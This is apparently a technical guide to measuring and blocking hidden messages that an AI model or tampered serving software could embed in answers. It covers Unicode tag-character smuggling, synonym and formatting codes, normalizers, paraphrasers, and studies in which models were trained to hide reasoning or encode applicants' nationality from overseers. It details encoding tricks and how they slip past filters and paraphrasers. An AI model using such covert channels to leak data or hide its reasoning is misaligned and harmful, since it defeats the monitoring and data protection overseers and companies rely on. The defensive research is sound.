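Estimating entropy from samples can lead a defender to underestimate how much information could leak. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves that the naive estimate, which treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, is too low on average because a sample misses rare outcomes. If a defender collects 1,000 answers to the same question and no two are alike, the naive estimate is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, even if the true figure is 300 bits. The Miller–Madow correction adds (K − 1)/2n nats, where K is the number of possible outcomes and n the number of samples. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. The correction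 helps only with ample data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) cites a proof by Paninski that, in the worst case, neither the naive nor the corrected estimate becomes reliable if the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of outcomes; the samples must far outnumber the outcomes. No one can collect that many samples of whole answers, so a defender should add up the entropies of the model's token choices, as Gaure and colleagues did.

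### What later processing cannot add

A secret passes through several steps on its way to the receiver. The sender hides the secret S in an answer A, the normalizer turns A into B, and the receiver's decoder turns B into a guess G. The data-processing inequality states that information about S can only shrink or stay the same along the way:

I(S;G) ≤ I(S;B) ≤ I(S;A)

The proof takes a few lines. By the chain rule, the information that A and B together hold about S can be split up in two ways:

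I(S;A) + I(S;B|A) = I(S;B) + I(S;A|B)

The normalizer produces B from A alone, so B adds no information about S once A is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(S;A) is at least as large as I(S;B). The same argument applies to the decoder.

Therefore, if the normalizer has removed a bit, no receiver can recover it from B, whatever computers or models the receiver has. But a test observes only one decoder's guesses, which can hold less information than the text does, so a poor result may only mean that the decoder was poor.

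The inequality also gives no protection if the normalizer has its own access to the secret. A paraphraser that runs with the same permissions as the assistant could read the key and write it back into the text, so the paraphraser should have access only to the answer.

### Running the test

A tester measures a leak by hiding a random secret in an answer with a working encoder, passing the answer through the normalizer, running the matching decoder on the output, and comparing the result with the secret. Metere did this 20 times for each of his text channels. When his software blocked an answer completely, the decoder received an empty text, so blocked answers counted in the measurement too.

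The secret message has to be random, because a receiver can often repair an English phrase by guessing. The encoder and decoder also have to work without the normalizer, or their own errors will be counted as the normalizer's success. Dimgba and Williams included a hidden message in their tests only if the decoder had recovered it perfectly from the unaltered text.

Suppose the sender uses synonyms and the tester ends up with 1,000 pairs of a bit sent and a bit received:

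| | Received 0 | Received 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent 0 | 375 | 125 |
| Sent 1 | 125 | 375 |

The receiver gets 75% of the bits right. As errors are equally common in both directions, the information per carrier is

1 − H(0.25) = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits

where H(0.25) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. Much of the 75% is worthless, since guessing alone gets 50%. With twenty synonyms in an answer, about 3.8 bits get through, and the 128-bit key takes at least 34 answers. To get near that figure, the sender needs a good error-correcting code, and *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that reliable signalling over a noisy covert channel always calls for such coding. An accuracy of 25% would leak just as much as 75%, because the receiver could reverse every bit.

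Accuracy is enough only in this symmetric case. Suppose a faulty normalizer leaves single spaces alone but converts only half of the double spaces. All the zeros and half of the ones arrive correctly, so the accuracy is again 75%. But a double space that reaches the receiver is certainly a 1, so each carrier conveys 0.31 bits instead of 0.19. A sender who knows about the fault can raise this to 0.32 bits by sending ones only 40% of the time. It is therefore best to calculate the mutual information from the full table of counts, but a test with evenly mixed random bits misses the sender's extra gain, so the capacity may be somewhat higher.

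Metere gives another reason to avoid the shortcut. If the normalizer turns every double space into a single one, the receiver always reads 0. If 48% of the bits in a random secret happen to be 0, the shortcut gives 1 − H(0.48), or about 0.001 bits, even though nothing got through. The full table gives exactly zero, because a constant output can't depend on the secret.

When the decoder's output does vary, chance produces small patterns in the table, and these inflate the estimate. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of the effect from the bias in entropy. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), and the naive estimate of each entropy is too low by roughly the number of outcomes minus one, divided by 2n. The joint entropy has the most outcomes and so the largest error, and it enters with a minus sign. For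 a table with r rows and s columns, what remains is an overestimate of

(r − 1)(s − 1) / 2n

again in nats. Metere subtracts this amount and sets negative results to zero. With 1,000 pairs and two possible values on each side, the correction is only 0.0007 bits. If each carrier had 256 values, the formula would give 47 bits for a channel that can't hold more than 8, a clear sign that 1,000 samples are far too few.

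The correction removes the average error but not the random variation between runs. With 1,000 pairs, a fully closed two-valued channel will show more than 0.0028 bits before correction in about one run in twenty. A real leak of 0.002 bits per carrier would be hard to distinguish from this noise. Over the 199 gaps in which the tomato answer can hold invisible characters, that leak would add up to 0.4 bits, six times the budget of 0.064. Testing against a smaller budget requires more trials.

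Pooling the results can also hide a leak. Metere combines all bit positions in one table. If a normalizer left half the carriers intact and reversed the other half, that table would show 50% accuracy and no information, yet a receiver who knew which carriers were reversed could read everything. Testing each carrier separately can miss a leak too. A sender can choose one synonym at random and then a second that agrees with the first for 0 and differs for 1, so that only the pair reveals the bit. The tester has to let the decoder use the whole answer and then compare entire secrets, or at least blocks of them.

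### Whole messages, correct bits and returned bits

Studies of hidden messages often report recovery instead of information, and the word can refer to different things. Dimgba and Williams measure separately how often the receiver gets the complete message, what share of the bits is correct, and how many bits the decoder returns at all. For a random 128-bit key, these can point in opposite directions:

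| What the decoder returns | Complete key? | Correct among returned bits | Bits returned | Bits leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all bits, one of them wrong | no | 99% | 128 | 121 |
| the first 40 bits, all correct | no | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| all bits, guessed at random | no | 50% | 128 | 0 |

Complete recovery is a lenient test for the defender. If each bit arrives correctly 99% of the time, the receiver gets a perfect 128-bit key in only 28% of transmissions, but the other keys usually have just one or two wrong bits. If one bit is wrong and the error is equally likely to be anywhere, the attacker needs at most 128 guesses to find it. Dimgba and Williams point out that a failure to recover the full message does not prove that nothing useful leaked. This qualifies their own result that rewriting stopped 103 of 104 synonym messages, since that figure measures only whether the complete message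 was recovered.

The number of bits returned is the least informative of these measures, because a synonym decoder will produce bits from any text that contains the right words. It is useful mainly for spotting a decoder that has stopped working.

### Comparing two readers

All of the measurements so far require an encoder that the tester knows. The definition of hidden content by Anwar and colleagues does not, because it compares the receiver with an equally capable reader who lacks the code, whom they call the Sentinel. Each reader attempts a task with and without the text, and the improvement in score is the information that the reader can use. The steganographic gap is the difference:

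Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Here I_rec and I_sen are improvements in a score such as accuracy, not Shannon information in bits. Suppose the task is to tell whether the company will accept the takeover bid. Without the text, both readers are right half the time. With it, the receiver reaches 95% and the Sentinel 52%, so the gap is 45 − 2 = 43 percentage points. Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives the normalized gap, 1 − I_sen/I_rec, which is 0.96 here. Nearly everything useful in the text is accessible only to the receiver. A defender can measure the gap before and after normalizing the text to see whether it closes. Anwar and colleagues also used the gap as a training target for a paraphraser.

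The result depends heavily on the choice of Sentinel. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a coin through a series of flips while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. With the same receiver throughout, the normalized gap was 0.92 against a Sentinel that had learned the task but no codewords, 0.29 against one that had learned only the codewords "Sun" and "Moon", and about zero against a copy of the receiver. The gap can also turn negative if the Sentinel is much weaker than the receiver. This happened in another experiment, where a small model gained more from lightly encoded reasoning than the larger receiver did from the original, because the small model was already worse at the task. Anwar and colleagues suggest trying several Sentinels. A gap that persists even with very capable ones is better evidence of a code than of a difference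 in skill.

The choice of task matters just as much. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the letters of written reasoning but left the numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to solve the mathematical problem, but it rose sharply when the task was to detect whether the text mentioned being under evaluation, which depended on the words. Similarly, a defender who tests only for leaked keys won't notice leaked customer names. A receiver might also perform badly on purpose during the test, or act on the hidden message only after the test is over.

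Information can leak even when the gap is zero. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, so that the tone predicted the lender's decision. An untrained model could also read the tone, and it and the trained model both predicted the decision with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. The gap measures how exclusive the information is to the receiver. That is suitable for monitoring a model's reasoning, where the worry is that overseers can't follow it, but for a company protecting a key, a leak that anyone can read is worse.

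In practice, measuring the gap also requires access to the receiver. The researchers had this access because the model was both sender and receiver in their experiments. A defender can't expect an accomplice outside the company to take part in the comparison, so the gap is most useful when the suspected receiver is a model the defender can run.

### Why zero leakage in a test is not an upper bound

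A test with fifteen encoders measures the most that those fifteen can get through, which is only a lower bound on capacity. Metere measured zero leakage for fourteen of his fifteen encoders, but his own image experiments show that a zero can mean little when the set of encoders is too narrow. A digital image stores each colour value as an eight-bit number, and the classic trick is to hide a message in the lowest bit, where no one can see it. When Metere reduced the 256 possible values to 128, a receiver who read the lowest bit did no better than chance, but a sender who moved the message up one bit still got 100% of it through. If he had tested only the lowest bit, he would have reported a closed channel. Reducing the values to 64 stopped both senders, but he acknowledges that a sender who moved up one more bit would succeed again.

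The same can happen with text. Metere's deterministic rewriter standardizes synonyms, contractions and the choice between active and passive sentences, and it left no measurable leakage when he tested it with encoders that used those same three features. The test confirms that the program works as designed, but not that it would stop a sender who uses odd and even word lengths, or a synonym that isn't on the program's list.

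Testing is better at finding holes than at proving there are none, and it finds more when the people who write the encoders have read the normalizer's code but did not help write it. Metere intends his set of encoders to grow in this way, with new ones for each industry's vocabulary and data fields. An upper limit on capacity has to come from counting the possible outputs or calculating their entropy. In the earlier example with four answers, 256 wordings of each and two release times, standardizing the spaces left 4 × 256 × 2 = 2,048 possible outputs, or 11 bits per answer. Even if every encoder in the test then scores zero, the true capacity could be anywhere from 0 to 11 bits, and only reducing the number of possible outputs further will lower the upper limit.

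## Putting characters and layout into one canonical form

The formatting carriers in the tomato answer hold 313 bits, and ordinary software can remove nearly all of those bits without a language model. The normalizer extracts the answer's content (its words, structure and record values) and writes it out again in one fixed way. The hard part is deciding what counts as content, since a character that has no effect in English can change the meaning of a word in Persian.

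### Cleaning the characters

A normalizer should first parse JSON and Markdown as the recipient's software would, then clean the resulting text. The same character can be written in several ways. For example, the zero-width space (Unicode code point U+200B) can appear in an answer as itself, as the escape `\u200b` in JSON, or as `&#8203;` in Markdown. A filter that searches only for the character itself misses the other two forms, which the recipient's software turns into the invisible character.

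Many characters have several encodings. The ñ in "piña" can be a single code point, U+00F1, or an n followed by a combining tilde, U+006E U+0303. Unicode treats the two as equivalent because they should always look and behave the same. Normalization Form C (NFC) replaces such equivalents with one standard encoding, usually the single code point. Form KC (NFKC) also merges characters that stand for the same thing but may look different, such as a superscript 2 and an ordinary 2.

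The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because it can remove distinctions that affect meaning. NFKC would turn "10²" into "102", and "1¼ litres" into "11⁄4 litres", which reads as eleven quarters, more than twice the original amount. The Consortium's FAQ page, *Normalization*, recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as user names, and a defender should do the same.

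NFC closes few channels by itself. It leaves invisible characters, Cyrillic letters and curly apostrophes unchanged, and it merges only two pairs among Unicode's 17 space characters. That leaves 15 distinct spaces, which could encode 777 bits in the 199 gaps in the tomato answer, though some of these spaces are conspicuously wide. The normalizer therefore also needs its own table that maps every space to the ordinary one and every apostrophe to the straight one. In English prose, it can also delete nearly all invisible format characters.

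Characters that look alike are harder to normalize. Unicode publishes a table for detecting them, which maps each character to a single representative of the characters it resembles. Two strings are confusable if the table turns them into the same string, called a skeleton. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) states that skeletons are not intended for display. The table maps the digit 1 to the letter l, so a normalizer that applied it to a whole answer would corrupt every number containing a 1.

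A safer rule changes only letters that don't belong in their word. Under the same standard, a string is mixed-script if no single writing system covers all its characters, as when "paypal" contains two Cyrillic letters. The normalizer can replace those two with their Latin lookalikes. Every letter in "scope" has a Cyrillic lookalike, so an all-Cyrillic version isn't mixed-script, but the normalizer can use the script of the neighbouring words to correct it. Each of the 70 o's in an English answer then has only one possible form.

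paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, advises developers to reject user names that contain look-alikes instead of converting them. That suits a sign-up form. An assistant that withheld answers for this reason would fail its customers, and the sender could use the silences as a signal.

### Spaces, records, Markdown and code

In prose, the normalizer reduces every run of spaces to one space and every paragraph break to one blank line. This removes 20 bits from the tomato answer. The normalizer must parse Markdown before changing its whitespace, because indentation can mark a nested list or a code block, and two spaces at the end of a line can force a line break.

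RFC 8785, an internet specification from 2020, defines a canonical form for JSON records. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields by name and writes each number in one way, so that 10.0 and 1e1 both become 10. The five fields of the gardening record then always appear in the order amount, crop, interval, season and unit, so their order can no longer carry 6.9 bits of hidden information.

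The specification leaves three things for the defender to handle. It doesn't clean the text inside a field, so that text has to go through the character steps first. It keeps lists in their original order, which is right for instructions, but in a list of ten companion plants whose order doesn't matter, the order can carry 21.8 hidden bits. Sorting the list removes those bits. The specification also stores numbers in a format that can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion, so the last digits of a long account number may change unless it is stored as text.

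A Markdown parser turns the answer into a tree of elements, such as a heading, a list with four items and a phrase in bold. The tree does not need to record whether the list used hyphens, asterisks or plus signs. A printer that always writes hyphens, and uses one notation each for bold and headings, removes all 7.6 bits that these choices could carry. It should also leave out comments and unused link definitions, which the reader never sees.

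Anything the tree does record survives. Choosing which five of 200 words to set in bold can carry 31 bits, four times as many as the choice of notation. The normalizer can remove bold type or apply it by a fixed rule, for example to the first phrase of each list item. It can't rewrite the identifier in a link without breaking the link. If it accepts only links from an approved list of 1,000 addresses, each link carries at most 10 bits instead of the 132 that a free 22-character identifier can hold.

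Program code needs a formatter for its own language. In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop, so collapsing the spaces would break the program or change what it does. A formatter parses the program and prints it again with standard indentation and spacing. But formatters often preserve some of the author's choices. Black, a popular formatter for Python, spreads a list over several lines if a comma follows its last item, unless an option turns this off. That comma has no effect on the program, so it can carry a hidden bit through the formatter. Python's built-in syntax-tree module can print a program while preserving fewer of these choices, but it discards comments. Both tools leave variable names unchanged.

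### One string through every step

Suppose a sender puts this record into the answer for the gardening app:

`{"crop":"__pin\u200b\u0303\u0430__","area":"1  m²"}`

The crop is "piña" in bold, with a zero-width space before the tilde and a Cyrillic letter at the end. The area contains two spaces.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the record | `\u200b\u0303\u0430` (18 ordinary characters) | U+200B U+0303 U+0430 |
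| Parse the Markdown | U+005F U+005F on each side of the word | the word, marked as bold |
| Delete format characters | U+006E U+200B U+0303 | U+006E U+0303 |
| Replace look-alikes | U+0430 | U+0061 |
| Apply NFC | U+006E U+0303 | U+00F1 |
| Collapse spaces | U+0020 U+0020 | U+0020 |
| Print the Markdown | the word, marked as bold | U+002A U+002A on each side |
| Sort and print the record | crop, area | area, crop |

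The result is `{"area":"1 m²","crop":"**piña**"}`. The word has changed from U+0070 U+0069 U+006E U+200B U+0303 U+0430 to U+0070 U+0069 U+00F1 U+0061. The superscript 2 (U+00B2) is still there, whereas NFKC would have turned it into an ordinary 2 (U+0032).

NFC has to run after the deletion. If it ran only before, the zero-width space would stop it from combining the n and the tilde, and deleting the space would leave them as two code points. An answer without the zero-width space would contain the single code point. The two answers would look the same, but a receiver could tell them apart, so each accented letter could carry a bit.

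Sorting fields before applying NFC has a similar effect. In a record with the German field names "Äpfel" and "Birnen", "Äpfel" comes first if the Ä is an A followed by a combining mark, because A has a lower code point than B, but second if the Ä is a single code point. Applying NFC afterwards makes the names identical in both versions of the record but leaves them in different orders.

Look-alike tables can also conflict with normalization. The long s (ſ) of old printed books resembles an f, so Unicode's look-alike table maps it to f, while NFKC maps it to s. "Teſt" becomes "teft" or "test" depending on which step comes first. Most of the 31 such conflicts that paultendo found involve styled versions of I, 0 and 1. NFC avoids the damage that NFKC does, but it leaves these characters unconverted before the look-alike step, so the normalizer should use its own short table, limited to letters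 from other scripts.

A useful check for such errors is idempotence, which means that running the normalizer a second time changes nothing:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

If applying the normalizer f twice to some answer x gives a different result from applying it once, the sender can submit either x or f(x), which have the same content, and get two different outputs. The choice can therefore carry a bit. NFC is idempotent, apart from rare exceptions in versions of Unicode before 4.1, and so is the look-alike mapping, but a chain of idempotent steps may not be, as the example with the tilde shows. A tester can run the normalizer on its own output for a large sample of answers and check whether anything changes. Passing this test is necessary but far from sufficient, since a program that changed nothing would also pass.

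Many assistants stream an answer in pieces, and two normalized pieces can form unnormalized text when joined. If one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, each is normalized on its own, but together they should become the single character "â". The normalizer can hold back the last few characters of each piece until it has checked the join.

These steps take little computing time. According to the Unicode Consortium, most text is already in NFC and software can confirm this very quickly. Waiting for the output causes a longer delay, because a normalizer can't sort a record's fields until the last one arrives or format a program until it is complete.

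### Deleting known characters or regenerating the text

Lists of bad characters go out of date quickly. Cisco's *understanding and mitigating unicode tag prompt injection* traces one technique to 11 January 2024, when the security researcher Riley Goodside used tag characters, an invisible copy of the basic letters, digits and punctuation, to hide instructions to ChatGPT in ordinary text. *ASCII Smuggling and Hidden Prompt Instructions*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, points out that models can also write tag characters in their replies, so an attacker can use them to get data out.

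The blog then demonstrated real exploits against Microsoft Copilot and a few other chatbots. Some vendors responded with fixes in their model APIs, according to a later post, Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits*. The same post describes a larger set of invisible characters, the 256 variation selectors, which normally choose between versions of a character's shape. Each can stand for one byte, so sixteen of them can hold the 128-bit key. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* warns that a filter for tag characters misses them. It adds that NFKC doesn't remove tag characters, so normalization alone doesn't protect against either set.

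Even a complete list can fail if the deletion runs only once. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, demonstrates this in Java, which stores each tag character as two halves. If a text contains the first half twice and then the second half twice, the middle two form a tag character. Deleting it joins the outer two into a new one, just as deleting "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab". AWS recommends both repeating the deletion until the text stops changing and removing any stray halves. Customers can also configure its Bedrock Guardrails filter to block prompts and responses that contain tag characters, but this stops the whole message instead of cleaning it.

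A normalizer that regenerates the text needs no list of bad characters, because its grammar specifies what an answer may contain, such as paragraphs, headings, lists and code blocks. For an assistant that writes only English, the grammar might allow about a hundred printable characters and a few signs such as ° and ². Even an invisible character unknown to the defender can't get through, because the printer can't write it. This is valuable against a persistent sender. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes covert channels in network traffic that automatically adjust to get past new filters.

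A fixed grammar also removes legitimate content that its designer forgot, such as a Greek quotation or a new emoji. Customers complain about missing text, so these mistakes are easier to correct than a failure to remove a hidden message, which nobody reports.

### What network normalizers removed and broke

Network engineers had faced the same trade-off earlier. In *Network Intrusion Detection* (2001), Handley, Paxson and Kreibich wanted to stop attackers from exploiting ambiguous internet traffic. Data travels in packets, which carry numbers showing their position in the stream. If an attacker sends two packets with the same position number but different contents, some computers keep the first and others the second, so a monitoring system can't determine which one the target will use. Their normalizer sits in the path of the traffic and can rewrite the second packet's contents to match the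 first's.

To find such ambiguities, they went through the headers field by field, asking which values each field could take, how an attacker might use them, what a normalizer could do about it and what that would break. This yielded more than 70 normalizations. They applied even those for which they knew of no attack, because an attack they had overlooked might still fail if they had "normalized away the degrees of freedom" it needed.

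Some changes were harmless. Setting unused padding bytes to zero affects nobody, because the receiver ignores them. They recognized that padding could serve as a covert channel but considered stopping such channels outside a normalizer's job. Other changes caused problems. Each packet has a counter that limits how many routers it may pass through. Raising a low counter helps ensure that the packet reaches its target, but it disables *traceroute*, a diagnostic program that uses low counters on purpose, and it can let a misrouted packet circulate forever. Clearing the flag that forbids routers to split a packet interferes with how computers find the largest packet a route can carry.

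Handley and colleagues left such decisions to each site and warned that engineers often undervalue the original meaning of a protocol. They also preferred to correct packets rather than discard them. If a bit that should be zero is one, their normalizer clears it, so that connections will survive if a later standard gives the bit a purpose. Likewise, replacing an unexpected space with an ordinary one is better than blocking the answer.

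A network traffic normalizer processed 100,000 packets a second in 2001, so memory was a bigger concern than speed. A normalizer that waits for all the pieces of a packet can run out of memory if an attacker keeps sending incomplete packets. An AI's answer can also exhaust the normalizer's memory if it opens a record and never closes it. Limiting the size of each record prevents this.

In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) used the term *minimal requisite fidelity* for the point at which normalization should stop, a level of fidelity that users still accept but that destroys covert messages. For what they call unstructured carriers, such as images, human perception sets this level, and a warden can add noise up to it. Noise could break a structured carrier such as a packet header, but the specification determines what each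 field means, so a warden can remove every difference that has no meaning. Fisk and colleagues concluded that a warden can completely eliminate certain channels this way.

JSON and program code are structured in this sense, since their specifications define which differences in spacing and order matter. Wording has no such specification, so it is closer to an image. Even with structured carriers, as Handley and colleagues noted, a normalizer can do little to prevent covert channels if attackers control the computers at both ends of a connection, because those computers can always hide a message in the data the packets carry.

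### Whether the clean-up is lossless

Metere calls his canonicalizer lossless. He argues that it removes only characters with no legitimate use in an agent's messages and preserves everything a person can see. He concludes that a company can safely switch it on from the first day. The canonicalizer left no measurable information in the character channels he tested, but his printed examples are all in English.

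The claim is nearly right for English prose. One exception is the flag emoji for England, which is encoded as a black flag followed by invisible tag characters. AWS acknowledges that its filter can turn the flags of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black ones, and considers this acceptable for most businesses. Filtering does more damage to other kinds of text.

| Text | Damage from a blanket clean-up | Rule |
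|---|---|---|
| Persian | without its zero-width non-joiner, the word for "a letter" becomes "names of" | keep a non-joiner only between two letters that would otherwise connect |
| Malayalam, Sinhala | "eyewitness" in Malayalam is misspelled, and "Sri" in the Sinhala for "Sri Lanka" loses its proper shape | keep joiners and non-joiners only in the letter clusters that Unicode specifies |
| Emoji | a woman farmer becomes a woman and a sheaf of rice | keep complete sequences from Unicode's emoji list, each in one standard encoding |
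| Arabic, Hebrew | punctuation and numbers can move to the wrong place | keep simple direction marks that change the display, and remove all others |
| Russian and other Cyrillic text | Latin letters replace some of the Cyrillic ones | replace a letter only if it doesn't match the script of its word and its neighbours |
| Units and formulas | under NFKC, "m²" becomes "m2" | use NFC, and write every superscript in one notation |
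| Chinese, Japanese | even NFC replaces some rare forms of characters, which may occur in names | before NFC, convert each to the standard character plus its variation selector, and keep that selector |
| Python | lines move out of their loops | exempt code from the rule for spaces and use a formatter |

The Persian, Malayalam and Sinhala examples come from the Unicode Consortium, which wrote its joiner rules for use in identifiers. Those rules still let a sender hide some data. Tamil, for example, needs a joiner in only one specific case, so most of the Tamil sequences that the rules allow look the same with or without one. A stricter rule is to keep an invisible character only if deleting it would change how the text looks. Persian writers also differ over where to use non-joiners, so a sender can hide one bit in each such word unless the normalizer takes one spelling from a dictionary.

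Direction marks need similar care. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but numbers and English names inside them run from left to right, so writers use invisible marks to position the punctuation between them. For the name in front of an email address, the Unicode Consortium permits three simple marks and forbids controls that stay in force until another control ends them. The same rule works for AI answers, but the normalizer has to put the characters into their displayed order before it deletes a control. In an example of Metere's, such a control makes the stored text "bob ot 001$" appear as "$100 to bob", so deleting only the control would show the reader the reversed text.

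Replacing Cyrillic letters with their Latin lookalikes can lose information even when the text looks the same. All four letters of the Russian word "роса" (dew) have Latin lookalikes, so a normalizer that replaced them would produce "poca". A search for the Russian word would no longer find it, and a screen reader would pronounce it as a Latin word. The rule in the table prevents this in a Russian answer, but it can still fail when an English answer quotes the word alone, because the neighbouring words are then all in Latin script.

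The customer's language setting or the company's own configuration should determine which exceptions apply. If a single Persian word in an answer were enough to allow non-joiners everywhere, a sender would include one to get the exception.

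## Rewriting the wording

Even after the tomato answer's formatting is normalized, a sender can still hide 32 bits in its synonyms, sentence forms, numbers and spelling, so four answers can carry the 128-bit key. A normalizer can standardize these choices with a fixed table that replaces every word or sentence form in a set with the same member. Or it can pass the answer to a paraphraser, a second model that rewords it.

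### A fixed table of substitutions

Suppose the table groups "big", "large" and "sizeable" and makes "large" the standard. The customer then sees "large" whichever of the three the sender wrote, so the 1.6 bits in that choice are lost. Metere's deterministic rewriter works this way. In his tests, even when an encoder sent two bits per word, the receiver got only 51.6% of the bits right, about the same as guessing.

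The synonym sets must not overlap, which is difficult to ensure because some words have several meanings. "Hard" can mean "difficult" or "firm", but a firm question isn't a difficult one. If the table pairs "hard" with both words, the output depends on the order in which the rules run, and a second run may change the text again. The rule for "hard" must therefore depend on the noun that follows. Replacements must also be grammatical. "Likely" and "probably" mean nearly the same, but "a likely cause" can't become "a probably cause". If a program turned "an adequate amount" into "an sufficient amount", the leftover "an" would be ungrammatical, and the receiver could use it to work out which word the sender had chosen.

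A general dictionary is a poor source of synonym sets. Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*, simulated a censor who swaps words for synonyms from WordNet, a large database of English. Some swaps changed a sentence's tense or meaning, and "not" could become "non". A table short enough for a person to check avoids such mistakes but covers fewer words.

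The table's main weakness is its coverage. If it lists 15 of the 20 synonym pairs in the tomato answer, five bits remain, and a sender who has read the table will use them. Much of the freedom in prose also involves more than single words. "Water the plants deeply once a week" and "Once a week, give the plants a good soak" differ in several ways at once, and no table of practical size could list all such variants. The token choices in an answer of this length hold about 300 bits, though some of those belong to facts rather than wording. The wording choices counted above hold 32. Metere acknowledges that a finite set of rules can't cover idiosyncratic phrasing, clause order and register.

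In return, a table is fast and predictable. Someone can read every entry before the company starts using the table, a wrong entry causes the same mistake each time, and no instruction hidden in an answer can change how the program works.

### A model that writes the answer again

A paraphraser generates new sentences, so it can change phrasing that no list of rules covers. How many hidden bits it removes depends on how it selects words.

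If the paraphraser always picks its most likely next token, the same answer always produces the same paraphrase. A sender with a copy of the paraphraser can then test drafts in private and submit one whose paraphrase carries the hidden message. To prevent this, the paraphraser should sample its tokens using random numbers that the sender can't see. The sender can still choose a draft that makes a certain wording more likely, but can't be sure of the result. Dimgba and Williams found no clear gain from randomizing their rewriter, but their sender never tried to predict its output, so their test provides little evidence about this danger.

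The paraphraser must also be unable to decode the hidden message. A copy of the model that hid the message might recognize the pattern and reproduce it. A weaker model is safer, and it may still paraphrase well because rewording an answer is usually easier than composing one.

Even a random paraphraser without the codebook leaves bits behind if it stays close to its source. Suppose it copies a share k of the synonyms and picks the rest afresh, with both words in each pair equally likely. Half of the fresh picks match the original by luck, so the receiver sees the wrong word with probability (1 − k)/2. By the earlier formula for errors that are equally common in both directions, each synonym carries

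1 − H((1 − k)/2) bits

For the twenty synonyms in the tomato answer, this gives:

| Synonyms copied | Wrong word at the receiver | Bits per synonym | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0% | 1 | 20 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.53 | 10.6 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 40% | 0.029 | 0.58 |
| none | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In practice, a paraphrase can stay very close to the original text. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) shows an answer about the benefits of exercise before and after GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased it. The paraphrase repeats two of the ten headings word for word. It also lists the same ten benefits in the same order, and the order alone could encode 21.8 bits.

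### Three bits per kilobyte

Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model could benefit from hiding steps of its reasoning from human overseers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to begin its answers to political questions with one of 18 stock sentences. Each sentence stood for a US election year, which the model worked out from the user's biography and which helped it infer the user's politics. With this code, the model's answers matched the user's views 80% of the time, up from 54% when it answered directly. Choosing the sentence at random didn't help, so the improvement came from the code.

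The researchers wrote their own encoders and decoders because testing a defence required better codes than the models of 2023 were likely to invent. An encoder hid random bits in an answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased it, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing. The test used about 250 questions each from AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, and AQUA-RAT, a collection of mathematical problems.

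Two of the six encoders adapted watermarking methods, which slightly raise the odds of certain tokens. A third opened the answer with one of 16 introductions, and a fourth had the chatbot start by stating its age, from 0 to 63. The last two gave a model a 30-bit string and let it choose how to hide the string, either directly or after planning in a private scratchpad.

The paraphraser also had two versions. One had instructions to keep all the information in the answer, which would include the chatbot's age. The other also received the question, with instructions to keep only the information relevant to it, so it could leave the age out.

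Paraphrasing almost always reduced the leak to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the two encoders that let the model choose where to hide the string got more than 1 bit through, and they also lowered the quality of the answers most. They mostly worked by using the string as a name or an acronym. One story took place in a town called NNOLMH, and the model suggested 6JUSHQ when asked for a password. The paraphraser kept both, as it normally should with names and passwords.

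A second check for suspicious strings catches many of these, but not all. If the string has n bits, and each side independently spots it in a fraction q of answers, Roger and Greenblatt estimate that about nq(1 − q) bits per answer get through. With 30 bits and q at 90%, that is 2.7 bits. In a further test, they let the sender replace any answer that looked suspicious with an innocent one, and acronyms still carried 2 bits per answer on average without raising suspicion.

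The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is often a useful starting point, but it describes only six encoders, and another could achieve a higher rate. It is also based on counting only complete messages. If a 30-bit string arrives intact in one answer out of twenty, the method counts about 1.2 bits per answer and treats the other nineteen answers as fully scrambled, even if most of their bits are correct. The researchers acknowledge that this underestimates capacity, though two other ways of estimating it led to similar conclusions.

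They also left out encoders designed to exploit a particular paraphraser's weaknesses. They reasoned that a developer would train the paraphraser after finishing the main model, so the defender would act last. But the owner of tampered serving software can study the paraphraser and then change the encoder.

The reduction is still large, since the token choices in the study's Llama 2 answers held more than 600 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing. But 3 bits per kilobyte is too much for a company with a strict limit on leaked information. The tomato answer is about 1.2 kilobytes long, so it would carry 3.6 bits, more than fifty times the limit of 0.064 bits per answer in the earlier example.

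### Six codes and two paraphrasers

In an appendix to their 2026 paper, Anwar and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing can remove one hidden bit from a text. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to summarize loan applications and, as a separate task, to accept or reject an applicant based on a summary. In their data, the correct decision was always to accept English applicants and reject Welsh ones. The financial details predicted the correct decision only about 70% of the time, so a model needed the applicant's nationality to do better. The summaries conveyed the nationality through one of six codes.

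Two of the codes used formatting (which the paper calls structural), two used wording (syntactic) and two used meaning (semantic). Before any paraphrasing, the model made the correct decision every time with all six.

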